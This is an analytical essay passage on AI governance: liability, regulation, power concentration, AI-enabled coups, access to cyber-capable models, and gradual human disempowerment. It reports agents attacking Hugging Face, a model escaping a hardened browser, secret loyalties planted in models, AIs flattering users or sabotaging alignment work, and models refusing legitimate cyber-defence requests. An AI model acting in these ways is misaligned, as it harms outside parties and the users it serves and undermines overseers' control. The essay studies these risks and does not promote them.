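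Customer pressure helps least when the harm falls on somebody else. Agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, which was not paying for their services, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing in the attack. Those customers had little reason to demand better monitoring of a test they did not know about.

Liability is the usual remedy for harm to outsiders, because a company that must pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it. In the expensive version of the example, a developer gains 3 by cutting its review. If the courts made it compensate its rival for the accident loss of 2 it causes, it would still gain 1, because it could keep the business it had won by moving faster. If people outside the industry could also recover more than 1, the developer would lose by cutting its review. So liability works in the example only if the victims can prove their losses and the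 developer can afford to compensate them.

Both conditions may fail in a catastrophe. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, several times what Anthropic raised in its record share offering. Courts also act only after the harm is done, which is too late if nobody survives. Amodei, as quoted by Mowshowitz, wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every safety law, but he does not think liability is enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

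### Regulation and effort

Stuart Russell went further in December 2025, saying that safe AI was possible but would not come without regulation. He demands that systems become millions of times safer, based on the risks that society accepts from other sources. Transformer mentions nuclear reactors and asteroid strikes among these sources.

A low estimate of the danger does not by itself answer this argument. If the acceptable chance of catastrophe were one in 100 million, even Pope and Belrose's 1% would be a million times too high. Because disasters are bad for business, a company might profit from reducing its risk from 10% to 1%, yet have no commercial reason to pay for further reductions. Russell's conclusion depends on the standard he sets and on the assumption that each further reduction is expensive. If better alignment made systems both safer and more useful, companies might get much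 closer to his standard on their own.

In the two-developer example, any legal penalty above 3 makes keeping the expensive review the best choice for each developer, and both then end at −2 instead of −4. Both would support such a penalty if it applied to both. This may be why Amodei, who heads an AI company, asks for rules that would bind his own company. His November proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and powers to stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards are no longer adequate for its capabilities. He welcomed the voluntary accord that leading AI companies had signed at the White House, but argued, as InfoCom reports, that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to put the public at risk.

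Such laws were still a long way off in the United States at the end of 2026. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that legislation had largely stalled under a Republican Congress that followed Trump's lead. Stanton thought this might change when the Democrats took control of both chambers in January, although the White House could still resist. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) cites AI safety experts who said Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. It also quotes Representative Greg Casar, who had joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

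How much harm competition does depends on how much effort reduces the risk from misalignment. Ryan Greenblatt thinks that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, competition is dangerous because it reduces effort, and developers with good alignment methods could still fail by applying them carelessly. Garriga-Alonso thinks ordinary development produces aligned models almost by default, in which case extra effort helps little and a race that discourages it does little harm.

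Greenblatt's claim is a judgement, since nobody has measured how risk changes with effort. The events of 2026 partly support it. The faults that led agents to attack Hugging Face became much less common when OpenAI ran the model under its usual safeguards, so applying known methods made a large difference. The events also suggest that companies try harder after visible failures. Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down after agents had openly attacked real organisations, doing little lasting harm. If a fault had stayed hidden, the companies would have had no such reason to stop, and competition would still have pushed them to go on.

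## Would controllable AI concentrate power?

Competition may wear away safety checks, but it also stops any one developer from dictating to the others. Quintin Pope doubts that this protection will last. In 2023 he argued that AI development favours large, rich organisations so strongly that power will become more centralised unless policy prevents it. His argument has five steps:

1. People can control AIs more easily than they can control one another, and further research will widen the difference.
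2. AI systems become more capable as developers spend more on them, so large, rich organisations will build the strongest ones.
3. Governments, companies and wealthy individuals will therefore be able to turn money directly into intelligence that is extremely loyal to them.
4. Present societies rely on two limits that this would remove. Nobody can closely control millions of people, and people with a lot of money are about as intelligent as people with little.
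5. Beyond some degree of centralisation, a society probably never recovers.

The first step is also the basis of Pope's optimism about alignment. The methods developers use to make a model honest would also let a dictator make it loyal. This fear makes most sense if AI does as it is told, because a regime would gain little from AI secret police with aims of their own. Pope told Oregon State University that his concerns came down to "very ordinary questions", such as who will have access to AI and who will benefit.

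A billionaire can already hire thousands of clever people, but employees can resign, leak documents or report a crime, and they are not much cleverer than the billionaire's opponents. Pope calls the present arrangement a "universal basic intelligence" that everyone receives regardless of wealth. Once people can buy loyal intelligence in any quantity, he expects wealth and power to accumulate very differently.

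Pope says less about why an extremely centralised society would not recover. East Germany's government fell in 1989 despite its enormous secret police, so for him to be right, AI would have to remove whatever usually brings such governments down.

### Surveillance and fixed values

An authoritarian government needs people it can trust to watch everyone else. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Boaz Barak writes that one percent of East Germans were informants, in addition to the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police. The same share of a country of 60 million would be 600,000 informants, any of whom might tire of the work or talk about it.

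Pope thought AI could do this work instead. He believed GPT-4 could already recognise forbidden opinions in written or transcribed messages, and that a weaker model would probably be good enough. The main obstacle was collecting and processing so many messages. Because smartphones are so common, he thought the system could follow much spoken conversation too.

In free countries, Pope worried more about manipulation. An attacker would build a model that imitates how a particular person learns and changes their mind. They would test sequences of messages and events on the model until one produced the desired belief, then arrange for the real person to experience it. Pope doubted that any model of the time could imitate a person well enough, though he thought this was because developers had not built models for that purpose. He proposed a "right to refuse simulation" as a protection. The attack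 remains speculative, and Pope's own argument that AI is easier to control than people gives a reason to doubt it, because anyone trying to influence a person can change only a small part of what that person sees and hears.

Surveillance could also halt social progress, the "values lock-in" that Pope fears. Abolition and women's suffrage began as minority opinions that many people in authority wanted to suppress. A censor that reads every message could stop such a movement while it still had only a few dozen members. If the censor's software also kept the values a ruler had given it, it could keep enforcing them long after the ruler died.

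### Officials who never refuse

Barak thinks a government could misuse AI in this way without any scientific breakthrough. He imagines AI agents replacing the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, and says that current models could arguably do much of the work already. The agency's leaders could then order large-scale tax investigations of their political enemies, and no agent would leak the plan or disobey an illegal order.

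Giving each agent good values might not prevent AI from concentrating power. An agent told to audit one taxpayer can do so properly without knowing that somebody chose the taxpayer for political reasons. A human official goes home, reads the news, and may notice that all the office's new cases involve the same party. A language model, Barak writes, "is born at the beginning of a task and dies at its end", so it may not get the chance to notice such a pattern.

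Officials and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders disobeyed during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. The slowness of large bureaucracies also makes it harder for leaders to impose their will on a country. AI could remove both obstacles. Contributors to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly expect AI to strengthen the executive at the expense of the other branches of government unless someone acts to prevent this. Their reasons include automated law enforcement, AI-written propaganda and greater use of emergency powers against fast-moving threats.

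Human refusal is an unreliable check on power, since the Stasi found plenty of people willing to work for it. Barak also points out that AI can extend oversight as well as surveillance. For instance, a court could have an AI compare every tax investigation in the country to look for political bias that no single auditor could see. But the court would need access to the records and an AI that the tax authority did not control.

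Secrecy makes such checks harder. Barak was writing just after his employer, OpenAI, signed a contract with the US Department of War. He says the contract forbids using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance of Americans, including the analysis of personal data bought from companies, and that for now OpenAI will not work with the department's intelligence agencies. OpenAI can also apply its own safeguards and send its own engineers. Barak thinks these safeguards can prevent mass surveillance without being perfect, presumably because a government would have to get past them repeatedly. He admits that abuse is much harder to detect in classified work and that it is too early to declare victory. He wants AI companies to track this risk as carefully as they track the risk of biological weapons.

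### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought examined the most extreme case in *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. They describe three ways AI could make this easier. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Somebody at an AI company could train a model with a secret loyalty that would persist when armies and ministries later adopted it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

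All three depend on AI that reliably serves the plotters, so progress on alignment could make a coup more practical. But some alignment research would also help prevent one. A secret loyalty is a hidden aim, and the tests researchers are developing to find hidden aims in models might reveal it whether it arose by accident or somebody put it there.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* noted that a successful coup would be evidence that alignment was working, since AIs capable of taking over a country would have handed it to the person who gave the orders. But the commenter also thought a coup attempt would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotters would have to trust their AI to take over, and could not easily use people to keep it in check. No dictator would want an army that took one soldier's message as permission to attack, so the July attack on Hugging Face gives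 plotters some reason for caution.

Nora Belrose weakly expects defenders to have the advantage over rogue AIs, mainly because power will be centralised. She argues that good people have kept bad ones more or less under control for millennia, and that good AIs should be able to do the same with rogue ones. A critic cited the transatlantic slave trade and the genocide of Native Americans as counterexamples. These examples undermine any hope that strong central power will be used well more than they undermine her claim about rogue AIs. States protected the slave trade for centuries, and Pope worries about rulers of that kind.

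A participant in the AI Optimism group's online forum had put the chance of doom below 5%, thinking mostly of extinction. They later said the chance was more like 20% if doom included lasting totalitarian rule and suffering on an enormous scale, and that most of the uncertainty was about governance.

### How quickly capable AI spreads

Pope accepted one strong argument against his own view. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but running it costs far less. Once an AI has learned a skill, its developer can offer that skill to many more people at little extra cost, so an organisation that employs most of the experts in a field has less of an advantage. He expected this to be one of the most important limits on centralisation. He had less hope for a shift from large models to small, specialised ones, because he thought these would be like ordinary software, which he considers somewhat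 centralising overall.

A model's skills spread furthest when its developer publishes the weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run it without permission. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap had grown slightly.

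Other measurements suggest a longer delay. Open models were about seven months behind on a furniture assembly test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's index, a gap of four months would become nearly eight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, says the gap on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. It also warns that the index tests models in a simple standard setup, without the software that companies train them to use.

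A delay of four to eight months is evidence against a permanent monopoly on AI, but it may still be long enough for a coup, or for a company to use its best model to build a better one. Comparisons of published models can also miss unreleased ones, such as the model responsible for most of the activity in the July attack. Open models keep up only while somebody pays to train them and gives them away. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), Barak worried that the United States was falling behind on open models while restrictions on closed ones increased.

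Very few organisations can match the spending at the frontier of AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Their investment had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4.

Running models may not stay cheap for everyone either. Two Epoch researchers estimated that the world's capacity to run them was growing three- to fourfold each year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to capacity would roughly triple each year, and the available computing power would go to whoever would pay most. The researchers say the two are hard to compare directly, so this is a rough guide.

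Even if everyone can use the same model, a ministry can afford to run far more copies than a citizen can. OpenAI recently used a new model to scan the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and prepare patches for 948 potential flaws. The search cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). That is about $1,270 per potential flaw, less than many experts would charge for a few days' work, but few volunteer software projects could pay for the whole search. Low prices per task give many people access to these skills, as Pope hoped, but the rich still have an advantage because they can buy a million tasks at once.

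Barak agrees that greater intelligence will require ever more computing power, and he fears that concentrated power "could be the 'default path'". But he does not think centralisation is inevitable. He argues that people and legislators can still decide how to balance efficiency, safety and individual freedom, and that no company, government or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence.

### Who may use the best hacking models?

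Preventing misuse usually means limiting access, which concentrates power in the people who keep that access. Pope warned in 2023 that rules creating long-lasting inequalities in access to the best AI were among the most likely to centralise power. He did not oppose all regulation. He thought a pause at every leading laboratory would let others catch up, while a pause at only half of them would let the rest pull further ahead.

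OpenAI faced this conflict with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, the company announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its internal safety policy. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

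OpenAI therefore released Astra widely but reserved its most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group included the US government and critical infrastructure companies, which OpenAI declined to name. Other defenders were to gain access later through Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work.

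There is a good case for this caution. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% it didn't refuse would matter a great deal if they let a criminal gang hack hospitals or power stations. OpenAI can also withdraw access from a customer who misuses the model, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

But the restrictions hurt defenders as well. Finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to block some legitimate work. Hugging Face had already run into this problem. According to Forlini, it tried to use Anthropic's models against the July attack, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. Some security researchers also complain that Daybreak Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open models with the safeguards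 removed.

OpenAI has tried to solve this by giving vetted defenders more than the public gets. In August it offered them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of its leading model at the time, after many had reported that the major companies' models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it says outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. It first gave the model to a limited number of customers who attack systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that OpenAI trained the model to be more cautious about what users intend. OpenAI also offers defenders $1 billion in credits, which they can apply for through its *Daybreak* programme.

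This has spread the benefits well beyond OpenAI's first testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models, and says Ukraine uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in widely used network equipment, and the manufacturer's repairs made people who never used the models safer too.

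They still have no say in who receives it. Most of the named recipients are governments or alliances of governments, and Barak worries more about governments using obedient AI than about any other institution using it. A model that can find flaws in a power station's software could find them in a journalist's phone. Nothing suggests that these agencies have used OpenAI's models that way, but a member of the public who suspected it would have to look for evidence without comparable tools.

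A longer delay before open models catch up reduces one danger but increases the other, so no length of delay minimises both. If the delay is about four months, OpenAI's restrictions give defenders that long to repair flaws before attackers can find them with similar AI, and the favoured users lose their advantage soon afterwards. A delay of four years would protect the public from criminals for much longer, but it would also leave a few organisations with superior hacking tools for all that time.

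Rules about who gets access to AI could reduce the concentration of power. Pope feared a panel with wide powers to approve or forbid uses of AI, because political groups would compete to control it. He wanted any such body to consider only specific safety concerns, defined as narrowly as possible and judged by the most objective measures available, with oversight and a right of appeal to stop political abuse. Under such rules, a small hospital or a critic of the government could get the same Daybreak tools as a ministry by meeting the same published security standards, and could appeal a refusal to someone outside OpenAI.

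## Could people lose influence even if every AI does what it is told?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture even if nobody seized power and every AI followed its instructions. Even if fair access rules gave a small hospital the same AI as a ministry, they would not give the government a reason to care about the hospital's patients once machines produced most of what it taxes.

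They start by observing that large institutions have, on the whole, served people. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary of the argument, notes that people have become richer, more numerous and longer-lived despite wars and pollution. Kulveit and colleagues credit this partly to controls that people use on purpose, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the rest to institutions' dependence on people. An army needs soldiers who will fight, and a company needs workers healthy enough to do the job. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, but it limits how badly an institution can treat people before it harms itself.

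Institutions depend on people to do their work, and AI that could do that work would end the dependence. It might also pursue an institution's goals more ruthlessly than human staff would. An institution that stops serving people can affect other institutions, as when rich companies gain influence over governments. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become permanent and, in the extreme case, end in human extinction.

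80,000 Hours describes how this loss of influence could begin with AI systems that perform well. A financial firm's AI trades better than its rivals' staff, and politicians with AI advisers win elections and keep their voters happy, so competitors copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI's strategy was better. Officials find that they do not understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. People notice only then that the systems are pursuing measures of success that do not quite match what is good for anyone.

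### Work and ownership

Economists commonly expect that people will always find some work. Even if AI is better at everything, its time is limited, so it makes sense to leave people the tasks at which they are least far behind. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, accepted this reasoning when he spoke to Wiblin, but he thinks it ignores the cost of involving people at all. Suppose robots run a warehouse day and night and a person confirms each shipment. The company has to wait while that person sleeps, check for mistakes and insure against them. If this costs more than the person's work is worth, the company does better without them even if they work for free. Duvenaud expects investors to stop paying for universities for the same reason, once automation offers a better return than education.

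The main economic objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a long online critique that calls itself "very rough", is that people who lose their wages may still own the machines. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, developers can quickly build more computers to run more AIs, which may push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs. People could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and share out the money. The critique expects a small fraction of people to own most of the wealth, which is a serious problem but leaves humans owning the economy.

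Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy, who before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs. As he understands it, they still missed most of the new wealth and ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. He adds that kings once owned everything and now have very little room to act.

The kings are the weaker example because they did not lose power gradually and by accident. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II fled an invading army. The aristocracy fits Duvenaud's argument better, although the people who overtook it were other humans. Both cases do support the more modest point that a legal title is worth only what others will enforce. Somebody who loses their savings today can go back to work, but a person living entirely on dividends depends on a government continuing to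 protect that income.

Workshop Labs, a project Duvenaud mentions, tries to postpone the problem by letting people create and own digital copies of their expertise. An experienced plumber, for example, might earn money from a copy of what she knows. This would help while her knowledge was worth buying, which may not be long if AI learns to do better plumbing without it.

### A worked example

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of resources and influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they become worse off. To use invented growth rates, if human and machine incomes start equal and then grow by 3% and 30% a year respectively, people become richer while their share of total income shrinks.

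| Year | Human income | Machine income | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 5 | 116 | 371 | 24% |
| 10 | 134 | 1,379 | 8.9% |
| 20 | 181 | 19,005 | 0.9% |

After 20 years people are about 81% richer but have less than a hundredth of the total. They could be entirely happy with this if the things they buy stay cheap. Duvenaud expects a period like this, perhaps a long one, in which goods and services become much cheaper and people live in luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling.

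He thinks the danger comes later, when people and machines have to compete for something that is hard to make more of, such as land or energy. Suppose a tenant in the example spends 10% of her income on land, and land rents rise in proportion to total income. Her rent would exceed her income during the thirteenth year. By the twentieth it would be more than five times her income, although she could afford 81% more of anything whose price had not changed.

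The same rise in rents would make a landowner rich, but Duvenaud doubts that the property would stay safe. He imagines 10 or 100 people living comfortably on one acre whose land and energy could instead support millions of virtual beings with a stronger moral claim. The rest of society might come to see the arrangement as "criminally decadent". This part of his argument is harder to assess because it depends on a change in moral opinion as well as prices.

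The example assumes that machine income does not belong to people, which the critics dispute. A tax of only 1% on machine income in year 20 would bring in 190, more than doubling human income to 371. A tax of 50% would give people about half of the total again. The growth rates alone are therefore little guide to whether people become poor. They do show that a small claim on the machine economy would keep people comfortable, and that people would lose a lot if they could no longer enforce it.

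The example also assumes two decades of uninterrupted growth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's work on accumulating risks from AI make a similar assumption, that AI will keep progressing while society changes around it. This criticism is fair, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes, wars or bans that stop the progress. Such events might save people's influence or destroy it in some other way, and a smooth growth curve cannot show which.

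### States without a need for citizens

Duvenaud thinks competition led states to start treating ordinary people well. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies than those that did not. If AI does the work and the fighting, a government can grow stronger without looking after its population.

Duvenaud expects the change to be pleasant at first. Politicians already rely on advisers, and with AI advisers they may represent voters better than they do now. He expects that people will then start to fear for their jobs, and every party will promise to keep humans in charge. But each government will find that it cannot keep the promise, because automation is too important to its economy and defence. He compares this to nuclear weapons, which nobody put to a referendum. He thinks competition will force whichever party wins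 to reduce its citizens' power. He does not fear that one party will take over and stay in power.

Protest could speed up this loss of influence. A state can tolerate people who block roads when most of the population has to be at work the next morning. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and unlimited time, Duvenaud thinks the state would have to restrict protest or collapse. Wiblin saw a tension in people losing power because they had become such effective activists, and Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant. A government that needs workers must also let them travel and go about their business without permission, and it would lose that reason to allow these freedoms if it no longer needed workers.

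A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would replace lost wages but might make politics nastier. At present one person can usually grow richer without taking anything from a neighbour. If everyone lives on payments from a fixed fund, one group can gain only if others lose. Suppose a fund of £100 billion pays £2,000 to each of 50 million people. If a well-organised group of 5 million gets its payments doubled, everyone else loses about £222 each. Each group then has a reason to want the others less educated, less free to speak and less able to organise. The government would also have to judge which ways of life deserve money. Duvenaud concedes that the argument is weaker if people can campaign together for a larger fund, since that would give them a common interest.

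Democracies already support many people who do no paid work. Pensions are expensive, but governments mostly protect them because pensioners vote. Duvenaud could reply that pensioners have powerful allies in workers, who pay for pensions and expect to need them one day, and that nobody would be a worker in the world he describes. Oil states are perhaps a closer comparison, since their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxes on their people's labour. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them, at least for some decades and while neighbouring states still depend on their own citizens.

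*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may neglect citizens whose work they do not need, but not that this would disempower everyone. Presidents, ministers and the heads of AI companies would keep their formal powers, and aligned AI would obey them. Power would become very unequal without anyone having to plan it, unlike in the coups that worry Tom Davidson and his colleagues. Whether a few people keep power or nobody does might matter little to most citizens, but it matters a great deal to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control.

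### Culture

A culture has always needed living people to carry it on. The Shakers, a Christian sect in America, required celibacy and dwindled to a few members because they found too few converts. An ideology that harms its followers usually declines in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens this limit. If machines could write an ideology's books, run its schools and do its followers' work, it could spread while its human followers did badly or died out. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls this a great point.

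According to the critique, people's money would still protect them. AI may produce nearly everything people read and watch, but people would choose what to pay for. Those who let addictive material ruin their lives would visibly do badly, while those who chose more carefully would gain status and attract imitators. The critique acknowledges that this argument is not conclusive.

Its weakness is that culture influences what people want to buy. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a company whose AI produces ever more addictive videos. Such a company changes its audience's preferences as well as satisfying them. Imitation protects people only if they can tell who is flourishing. If a teenager learns about other people's lives mostly from AI-written posts, she may copy people who aren't flourishing. Duvenaud expects AIs to eventually pass ideas mainly to one another, and human customers would have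 even less influence over those exchanges.

### How one loss could lead to another

The three parts of the argument support one another, and each looks weaker alone. Owners of capital are safe if the state enforces their rights. The state will probably do so if voters insist, and voters will insist unless they come to believe that handing everything to AI is modern and fair. Suppose companies that have automated most of their work pay for a campaign to abolish the tax that funds a basic income. If they succeed, people will have less money for their own campaigns, and the next vote will be harder for them to win.

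These connections can also work in people's favour. Citizens who are rich and free today can use their votes to protect their wealth and their wealth to protect their votes. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make the harmful cycle stronger than this helpful one, because a country that gives up growth to protect its citizens may fall behind one that does not. How strong this pressure would be is an empirical question, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that their paper is too abstract to help answer it. It asks for concrete cases in which leaders would gain a lot by doing something that badly hurt people, such as ending food production.

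### Critch's machine economy

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Andrew Critch divides industries into two groups. The machine economy includes mining, construction, manufacturing, freight and other industries needed to build and maintain machines. The human economy includes health care, farming, education, entertainment and other industries that serve people and are of no use to machines. Critch fears "industrial dehumanization", in which the machine economy becomes able to sustain itself and grows while the human economy shrinks. People would then die from pollution, resource depletion, war or some combination.

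He does not expect alignment to be easy. He gives a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first AI systems with human-level general abilities and die out as a result. He gives a further 50% chance of extinction through industrial dehumanization, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. So if people survive the first danger, he thinks the second is about 77% likely to kill everyone. He treats the two as separate because obedient AI systems would not prevent the second.

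People could lose influence even if every AI does what it is told, because some people would give orders that lead to that loss. Critch expects 1–10% of humanity to tolerate this loss and gain power from it until AI replaces them too. He calls their attitude "successionism", meaning that they accept machines as a species that will replace humanity. Some successionists care only about their own goals or cannot see beyond the next few years, some think humanity deserves to die, and some regard AIs as humanity's children. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he believes more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, share this attitude.

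That estimate comes from private conversations, not a survey, and people may say bolder things to a colleague about humanity's end than they would act on. In any case, the share matters less than what the other 90–99% can do. They would own most of the world's wealth at the start and have a very strong reason to stop a process that was killing them.

Critch proposes strengthening the human economy. Hospitals, farms and schools need living customers, so the companies that run them have a commercial reason to lobby for laws that keep people alive and well. He wants humanity to have as much influence over regulation as a successful industry lobby. He has founded a health-care company, which shows he is sincere but also gives him a personal interest in the conclusion.

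Critch does not explain how these industries would keep their political protection. A hospital company has influence while its patients can pay. If people earn nothing, the money must come from their property or from the state, and the company's influence then depends on the political protection it was supposed to secure. The company may also find it more profitable to sell its computers and buildings to the machine economy than to keep treating patients. Critch's plan could still delay the loss of influence, since a health industry that grows rich from AI in the next few years could spend that wealth on politics before the machine economy outgrows it.

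### Would loyal AI advisers raise the alarm?

People who expect alignment to succeed can answer all these stories by arguing that an AI that serves its user will warn them before they lose their influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies this argument to the leaders of the strongest countries and AI companies. There might be only a few dozen of them, and each could have a truthful AI adviser far cleverer than any human. None of them would want to lose power. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep, and AI could help them negotiate. The critique's rough guess is that the disempowerment of all humans despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

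Duvenaud replies that people often see a disaster coming, such as a world war, and cannot coordinate to stop it. An adviser can tell a leader what will happen if everyone carries on, but the leader may still lose by being the first to stop.

Suppose two companies compete, and one lets its AI make every decision within seconds while the other waits for its directors to meet. The directors may understand that they would lose influence by copying their rival. But if waiting would drive them out of the market, they will have to either let an AI make the decisions or let the company fail.

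But the directors can remain in control without approving each decision. They could tell their AI to compete as hard as it can, follow their wishes about what to do with the proceeds, and let them replace it at any time. An aligned AI could do this while making decisions as quickly as its rival. The dispute is then about whether keeping people in charge puts a group at a disadvantage once or repeatedly.

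Keeping AI under human control puts a group at a much greater disadvantage if it slows growth every year than if it has a single upfront cost. If two groups start with equal wealth that grows by 30% a year, and one spends 10% of its wealth at the start on making sure its AI stays loyal, that group will still be 10% poorer than the other after 20 years. If human control instead lowers its growth to 25% a year, it will have less than half the other's wealth by then, and the gap will keep widening. Optimists about alignment have some reason to expect the smaller, one-off cost. But if each new generation of AI needs expensive new checks, the cost recurs, and the argument of Kulveit and colleagues becomes much stronger.

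Ordinary citizens are in a weaker position than directors or presidents. A loyal AI adviser might explain to an unemployed driver why his government no longer needs him, but the driver would still need a way to put pressure on it. Duvenaud also doubts that governments would allow citizens to have AI powerful enough to organise an effective protest or a coup. They would keep the best models for themselves. The advisers would therefore help people who already have power the most, which fits the critique's prediction that a few people would keep control while the rest lost it.

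An AI that works for an institution may also obey the institution's rules at the expense of the people it serves. A pension fund's AI might faithfully maximise returns, as the fund's rules require, and invest in companies that are putting the fund's own members out of work. It would have followed every instruction correctly, even though no member chose the result. A member's personal AI could object, but the fund's AI would not be required to take the objection into account.

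*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to build the best case for the view it criticises, and the case turned out to be more convincing than expected. In its scenario, about 20 leading AI companies operate in several competing parts of the world, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for particular customers. People buy AIs that flatter them and play down what humanity is losing. They adopt beliefs that make their behaviour seem reasonable, such as that it is fine for an AI to spend resources on its own projects. The minority who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

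The AIs in this story are slightly misaligned. They do not seek power, but they are not fully truthful and do not quite represent their users' interests. According to the critique, this halfway state is unlikely to last, because millions of AIs could work on alignment for years at more than 100 times human speed. They would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would be a case of the older fear, hostile AI. However, research would not help if customers preferred an AI that told them comforting things.

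The critique also suggests leaving much of this work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond with the help of better AI. This is its weakest argument. 80,000 Hours warns that people who have lost some power may be less able to prevent further losses. The evidence will be clearest after people have lost much of the influence they need to act on it.

### Does selection favour hostile AI?

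A related argument is that competition among AIs will work like evolution. If many kinds of AI exist and the most successful ones get copied, later AIs will have whatever traits made the earlier ones successful, whether or not anybody wanted them. Dan Hendrycks makes this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Duvenaud expects competition to produce "locust-like" beings that value growth for its own sake.

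Quintin Pope rejects the claim that selection will favour hostile AI. His reply to the sharp left turn also applies here, because natural selection and the selection of AIs have different causes. Wild animals spread by surviving and breeding for themselves, whereas companies decide which AIs to copy and how to train them, and a model that attacked its users would not sell. This process is closer to dog breeding, which has produced animals much friendlier to people than wolves are.

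Pope's objection is a good answer as long as people do the choosing and can see what they are choosing. It works less well against a version of the argument that doesn't rely on AIs being hostile. Customers select the models, but competition also affects which customers grow. If companies that rarely consult people grow faster than companies that often do, they will own more and more of the world's AI. This could happen even if the AIs are obedient and friendly. So Pope's objection removes one reason to expect cruel machines, but it leaves the economic pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe mostly unchanged.

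### Would a world run by AI be a bad one?

One reason 80,000 Hours lists for not worrying is that disempowerment might turn out well. People could flourish in a society managed by kind, competent AIs, or they could decide that AIs are worthy descendants. David Dalrymple holds a view of this kind.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and says it could be a grave mistake to keep aligned AI out of power. The critique describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. An AI that understood what people wanted and was better than they are at getting it might increase their real control over their lives, much as someone who hires a good lawyer gives up many decisions but is more likely to win the case.

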